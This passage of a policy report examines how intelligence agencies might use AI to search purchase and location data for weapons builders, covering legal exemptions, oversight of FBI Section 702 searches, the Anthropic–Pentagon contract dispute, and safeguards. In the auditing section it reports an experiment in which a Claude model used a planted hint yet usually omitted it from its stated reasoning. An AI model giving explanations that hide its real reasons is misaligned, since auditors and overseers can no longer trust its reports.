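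Much of this is inference, because British freedom of information law does not cover the intelligence agencies. Privacy International relied instead on speeches by agency directors, reports about police forces and examples from other countries. Investment is better documented. Privacy International notes that in July 2025 the government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund a further £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. None of this shows that a British agency is searching for weapons builders in this way.

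The findings on exemptions are firmer because the law is public. Intelligence agencies are not subject to the UK's General Data Protection Regulation and follow a separate part of the Data Protection Act, according to *Scope and key definitions*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO. A national security exemption can release them from most data protection principles, from people's rights over their data and from the duty to report breaches. The ICO says they must still have a lawful basis for using the data and keep it secure.

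Privacy International also refers to exemptions from human rights and equality law, though these are limited. The government accepts in its own codes that the agencies must respect Article 8, and equality law allows discrimination for national security only if it is proportionate. Privacy International wants Parliament to fill gaps in the 2016 Act and ban some uses of AI, particularly in automated decisions.

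The government describes its rules on bulk personal datasets as "robust, transparent and proportionate". A minister or judge also has to approve most of the intrusive steps, whatever software the agency uses. However, an official who approves the use of a dataset does not necessarily examine the model that will search it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credits the government with reducing some AI risks, especially to national security, but calls the law on AI as a whole "patchy and confused".

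The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It does not apply to AI systems that anyone supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. If police use the same system for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. It bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, and it will set stricter rules for many police systems once those rules take effect. An intelligence agency that searched for weapons builders with its own model would have to follow national law and the Convention, but not the Act.

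### Data that European agencies buy

Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by a Berlin think tank, collects what is publicly known about European agencies' purchases of commercial data:

- **Hungary:** At least three intelligence services have used Webloc since 2022. This tool tracks phones through data from the advertising industry.
- **Austria:** The interior ministry bought Tangles, a related tool that can include Webloc, but will not say whether it uses the location feature.
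- **Norway:** The intelligence service bought records about communications, and the national oversight body found this unlawful. The defence ministry now applies its rules for openly available information.
- **Netherlands:** The agencies acquired several datasets, mostly containing tens of millions of records. Overseers found in 2018 and 2024 that they had not applied the law properly, and the government announced improvements in 2025.
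- **France:** The foreign intelligence service asked in 2021 for a law allowing it to buy browsing data. Parliament has not passed one, and nobody outside knows whether the service buys the data anyway.

Interface also surveyed oversight staff from 11 democracies, including the United States and Canada. All but one delegation said nobody tells them when an agency signs a new contract for such data, and none had binding power to stop such a contract.

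British agencies need approval to keep a bulk dataset, even if they bought it. But they need no third-party warrant to search data on a company's own system if ordinary commercial customers can buy the same access. Interface concludes that Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States lack a coherent law covering commercial data from purchase to deletion.

Buying the data can also harm security. Journalists obtained 3.6 billion location records that revealed the movements of intelligence and military staff, and hostile governments can buy similar data. A company that sees an agency's searches may work out whom or what the agency is investigating.

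### A search of every purchase of one product

Suppose MI5 wants an AI model to examine every order placed in Britain over two years for a small laboratory fermenter. The suppliers have 50,000 customers, nearly all of them innocent.

MI5 could ask the suppliers to search their own records and report unusual orders. The code *Intelligence services' use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025) explains that the warrant rules do not apply when a company's employee examines the data and reports back. If MI5 searched the suppliers' systems directly, it would need a warrant from a minister and a judge, because customer lists are not public. It would need an ordinary dataset warrant to copy and keep the records. The lighter rules would probably not cover customer records, except perhaps if MI5 used them to train a model.

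One provision could weaken these controls. When an agency first obtains a dataset, it may delete most of the records, keep only those about people of potential interest, and use the smaller set without bulk authorisation. An AI model could reduce 50,000 customers to a short list this way. But the government's code forbids using a dataset for investigations before authorisation, so it is unclear whether such filtering would be allowed. The government should settle this explicitly.

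Whether the search is proportionate would depend first on how many weapons builders need the product. If they could easily use brewing equipment instead, the search would expose thousands of people's purchases for little benefit.

MI5 would also have to show that suppliers could not catch suspicious buyers themselves. Its best argument would be that a buyer can split an order among several companies, so that only someone who sees all the companies' records would notice. If suppliers already catch nearly all suspicious buyers, the central search would be hard to justify, because the code rules out an intrusion when less intrusive means could reasonably obtain the same information.

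The number of innocent people flagged also matters. Suppose only one customer in ten years is a plotter, and MI5 runs the search annually with the tests from the earlier example, which catch 90% of plotters and wrongly flag 1% of innocent customers. One test would produce about 5,000 false flags over the decade. Requiring a flag from each of two independent tests would reduce that to about 50 and still give about an 80% chance of catching the plotter. Preventing a biological attack would easily justify 50 phone calls or visits, but 50 house searches would be much harder to defend.

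The code requires MI5 to include in its warrant application any information that weakens its case, and this should include its estimate of false positives. MI5 may inspect a company's data beforehand to judge whether access would be worthwhile, and could use that inspection to measure the error rate with planted orders.

The minister and judge would also need to know what MI5 planned to do with the records afterwards. Deleting the records of unflagged customers within days would make the search easier to justify. Adding everyone's phone locations, or later using the list to look for illegal distillers, would make the search far more intrusive and should require a new decision. If order-splitting were a real problem, a search limited to order records, with two good tests and prompt deletion, would probably be proportionate, but searching everyone's online shopping for the same plotter probably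 would not be.

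## Who oversees the agencies and whether they can check AI searches

If a minister and a judge let MI5 search two years of fermenter orders, somebody would still have to check that MI5 deleted innocent customers' records and did not use them for anything else. CSIS thinks judges and independent auditors can keep such searches within limits, while Scott expects agencies to use them against critics of the government. The best-documented test of such oversight is the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702. Overseers reduced the misuse, but it took about five years, and they relied on records of who had searched for what.

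### What each overseer can see and stop

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court | Section 702 rules and reports of violations | Collection or searches under rules it finds unlawful | Depends on the government to report violations |
| Congressional committees | Secret briefings and agency reports | Funding and legal powers | Slow, and members cannot discuss secrets in public |
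| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Nothing directly | The president can dismiss them |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Secret records of counter-terrorism programmes | Nothing directly | One member out of five |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrant applications, agency systems and staff | Most intrusive warrants, before they start | Can approve a dataset without examining the model that will search it |

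The FISA court can require the government to change a rule before it approves another year of collection. Since 2024 it has had to hear from an independent adviser, who can argue against the government. But it learns of most violations from Justice Department lawyers, and it has no authority over purchased data or collection under Executive Order 12333. A few members of Congress and their staff may attend its hearings.

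Inspectors general can question officials and publish what they find, but they can only recommend changes. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

He removed three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in the same month, leaving the Republican Beth Williams as its only member. A judge ruled two of the dismissals illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The case was still open in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board. Travis LeBlanc, one of the two members whose dismissals were ruled illegal, told Hendrix, in *Watching the Watchers*, that the board cannot conduct business without three members. Its staff can still publish reports. A full board approved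 the project that led to the 2026 report on Section 702, but no full board voted on the findings. The board's legal remit is counter-terrorism, so a search aimed only at a foreign state's weapons programme might fall outside it.

Britain's commissioner leads the judges who approve warrants and the inspectors who visit the agencies. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a separate court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but few targets learn that an agency watched them. British overseers also depend on agencies to admit mistakes. In 2019, for example, MI5 told the commissioner about serious failures in how it stored and deleted intercepted material. The tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had been holding some of it unlawfully since 2014.

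### How the FBI misused its searches

Justice Department lawyers noticed a sharp rise in improper FBI searches in about 2016. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) says the lawyers blamed many of these searches on staff who fundamentally misunderstood the rules. Staff could also search for many names at once, so one mistake could produce many violations. In 2018 the FISA court found that the FBI's practices violated the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI changed its systems in 2019, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

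Some of the FBI's searches were political, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). It also lists baseless searches for members of Congress and journalists.

One of the most effective reforms changed a default setting. Until the summer of 2021, FBI searches included Section 702 messages unless the user opted out. The FBI then made users opt in, and searches for Americans fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second half, according to PCLOB. Most of the earlier searches were therefore probably careless rather than malicious, though they still exposed people's private messages.

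Under stricter checks introduced since then, a supervisor or lawyer approves each search for an American in advance, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each review it afterwards. In 2024 Congress made the approval and the Justice Department review legal requirements. It also barred political appointees from approving certain sensitive searches and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Staff involved in a violation immediately lose access to the raw data for a time, according to the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

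In the first year under the 2024 law, 98.66% of the audited searches followed the rules, and most violations were clerical errors such as typos. At that rate, about 100 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have broken the rules. But FBI searches involving politicians, the media, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The inspector general would not conclude from one good year that the problems were over, and noted that the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies.

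### What AI makes harder to check

The official figures also leave out some searches. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff could use a filtering tool to pick out Americans' messages without anyone approving, counting or auditing the search. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, a secret FISA court opinion in March 2026 found that the FBI was using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools. The Brennan Center concludes that nobody knows how many searches the FBI made in 2024.

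PCLOB's staff think the first tool probably did little harm to privacy, because it mostly returned messages that the original search had already found. Even if they are right, officials had used software that overseers did not know to count. An AI agent poses a larger version of this problem, because when asked to look into one suspicious company, it might open thousands of records in an order no analyst chose.

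Inferences are harder to audit than searches. Suppose a model searches a supplier's customer list and purchased location data for signs of weapons work, and writes that one customer regularly visits a mosque. The log would show a lawful question about laboratory equipment, so an auditor would have to read the model's answers and working notes to find the remark about religion. Such remarks may also be wrong. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%.

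An auditor may also be unable to find out why a model flagged somebody. An FBI agent has to write down the reason for a search and can be questioned about it later. A model can give a reason too, but it may not be the real one. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, when an older Claude model used a planted hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Overseers could instead test the model directly. If the agency kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the files it read, an auditor could remove one fact, such as the customer's nationality, and run the search again several times. If the flag usually disappeared, nationality had contributed to it. This is easier with an open-weight model because the agency can keep an unchanged copy indefinitely, whereas the developer of a closed model may alter or withdraw it.

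Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Inspectors see more than campaigners such as Privacy International do, but they can test only the systems they know about.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI company can try to limit surveillance through its contracts. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon put Claude on classified military networks but barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

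On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a product out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic argued that the law allows too much surveillance, because agencies can buy personal data without a warrant and analyse it with AI. Anthropic also considered AI too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, so the contract did not need to. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse work that the military considered lawful and necessary. A defender of the Pentagon could add that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to defend a country.

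The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government that spring. She said it was not for her court to decide the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Huddleston, 2026, *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*). In May the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

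In August the California court ruled that the supply chain risk designation it reviewed was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which allowed the Pentagon to go on removing Claude, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

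### Why a contract is a weak substitute for law

One company's refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon's classified networks, because the Pentagon found eight other suppliers within about three months. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon bans mass domestic surveillance. However, the Pentagon does not count its data purchases as surveillance, so it could agree to such a ban and keep buying Americans' records.

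A supplier may also be unable to see what an agency does on a classified network, and it can drop a restriction if it wants the agency's business. People whose records the agency searches usually cannot sue to enforce the supplier's contract, which they have never seen. An agency could also avoid a supplier's terms by running an open model, just as a weapons builder can use one to avoid a company's safeguards.

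Anthropic's terms drew public attention to the purchase of personal data, and a company can write such terms faster than Congress can pass a law. Huddleston, of the Cato Institute, argues that Congress should limit how agencies use government data, restrict bulk purchases and require warrants where appropriate. Such limits would apply to every supplier and to models that agencies run themselves.

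### Who bears the cost of wider searches

A person whom software wrongly flags may face questions at the border, lose an immigration application or end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. Analysts have a reason to forward weak flags, because managers are more likely to blame them for missing an attack than for troubling an innocent person. Few wrongly flagged people learn what the software concluded, so official complaint figures would miss most of the harm.

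Researchers have measured some effects of earlier security campaigns, though not of AI searches. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022, after a series of federal investigations into links with China. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 42% were afraid to conduct research. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond, but the survey suggests that investigating a few scientists can frighten many others. Scientists who fear investigators may be slower to report a colleague who worries them.

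Searches aimed at a minority can also produce very little. After September 11, a New York police unit mapped where Muslims lived, shopped and prayed. A senior officer testified in 2012 that its work had not led to any terrorism investigations in the six years he had been there.

Surveillance can also deter people from reading about sensitive subjects. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles, on subjects including dirty bombs and chemical weapons, fell by roughly a quarter in the two months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in June 2013. Changes in the news may explain part of the fall. A biosecurity student or a journalist has good reasons to read such articles, and might also avoid ordering unusual supplies if every order were included in a national search.

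Agencies have turned security powers on political opponents before. During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran about 1,500 agents against civil rights, anti-war and women's groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Just Security warns that the Trump administration's labelling of some foreign groups as terrorists could let agencies investigate Americans with only slight connections to them. A unanimous oversight board argued in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for repression because it does not allow agencies to monitor everything an American says. That argument would not apply to a national search of purchases and movements.

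### What the safeguards would cost in detection

**Logged and audited searches.** A useful log would record every file that software opened and every conclusion it saved, not just the names an analyst typed. The computer could do this automatically, so logging would hardly slow an investigation. Audits are a greater burden. Justice Department officials suggest that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of punishment may have discouraged FBI staff from making useful searches, although nobody has shown that this caused them to miss a plot. Agencies could reduce the problem by punishing deliberate abuse and responding to honest mistakes with training.

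People could not review millions of automated searches individually, but they could check a random sample. If auditors examined 300 searches and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all searches broke the rules. A sample could easily miss one official looking up a political rival, so people should review every search that involves a politician, journalist or religious group. That would be manageable at the 2025 level of 839 FBI searches a year.

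Software could examine purchases under code numbers, and investigators would need a warrant from a judge to learn a flagged customer's name. This would work best if few customers were flagged. In the earlier example of a supplier with 50,000 customers, a single test would send about 500 cases to the judge, and using two independent tests would reduce that to about nine.

A good second test often requires the customer's name, for example to ask a university whether the customer works there. The supplier already knows the name and could ask instead, but a dishonest or careless supplier might not. A judge who demanded probable cause would also reject many early leads that later proved correct. Congress could set a lower standard for revealing a name than for reading messages, and allow an exception in emergencies. Most cases would then be delayed by perhaps a day or two, but some real plotters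 would still remain unnamed.

**Encrypted matching** lets an agency and a supplier find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Both turn each name into a number, x, by the same method. The agency raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the supplier raises its own to a secret power b, using arithmetic that is impractical to reverse. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ, a name on both lists ends up as the same number, while the other names remain hidden.

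This protects innocent customers very well, but it finds only people the agency already suspects. It might have matched the Cologne plotter's order for castor beans with his police file, but it could miss a suspect who used a false name or a different spelling. An overseer would also have to approve the agency's list, since an agency could otherwise add thousands of protesters to it without the supplier noticing.

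**Purpose limits.** Congress could forbid agencies to use records from a weapons search for immigration, tax or ordinary criminal cases. Huddleston points to census and statistical records, which already have this kind of protection. The rule would barely affect weapons detection, though police would lose evidence of other crimes. Limits on bringing other records into the search would hinder detection more. For example, an investigator might be unable to connect a chemical purchase with a hospital's report of an unexplained poisoning unless the law made an exception for threats to life.

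The FBI already has a similar limit. It can search messages from only about 3% of Section 702 targets, those relevant to its own open national security investigations. If a plotter writes to any other target, the FBI will not know unless another agency notices and passes the message on. The permitted uses of surveillance data also tend to expand. In 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to the permitted uses of Section 702, and told agencies to make the data available for checking foreign travellers.

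An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a power. Lawmakers renewed Section 702 without changes in 2012, but they required separate rules for searches when they renewed it in 2018, and approvals and audits in 2024. If a deadline passes without agreement, agencies can lose a useful power along with a harmful one. The law that expired in June 2026 let existing collection continue, which avoided a sudden loss but also reduced the pressure to agree.

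Lawmakers also need the evidence before they vote. Three days before that deadline, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that the FBI would not start releasing the records Cato had sued for until 15 August, and that the first release would be 128 pages. If Congress ever authorised a national AI search for weapons builders, it could make the power expire automatically unless the agency first published how many people it had flagged, how many it had investigated and how many were building a weapon.
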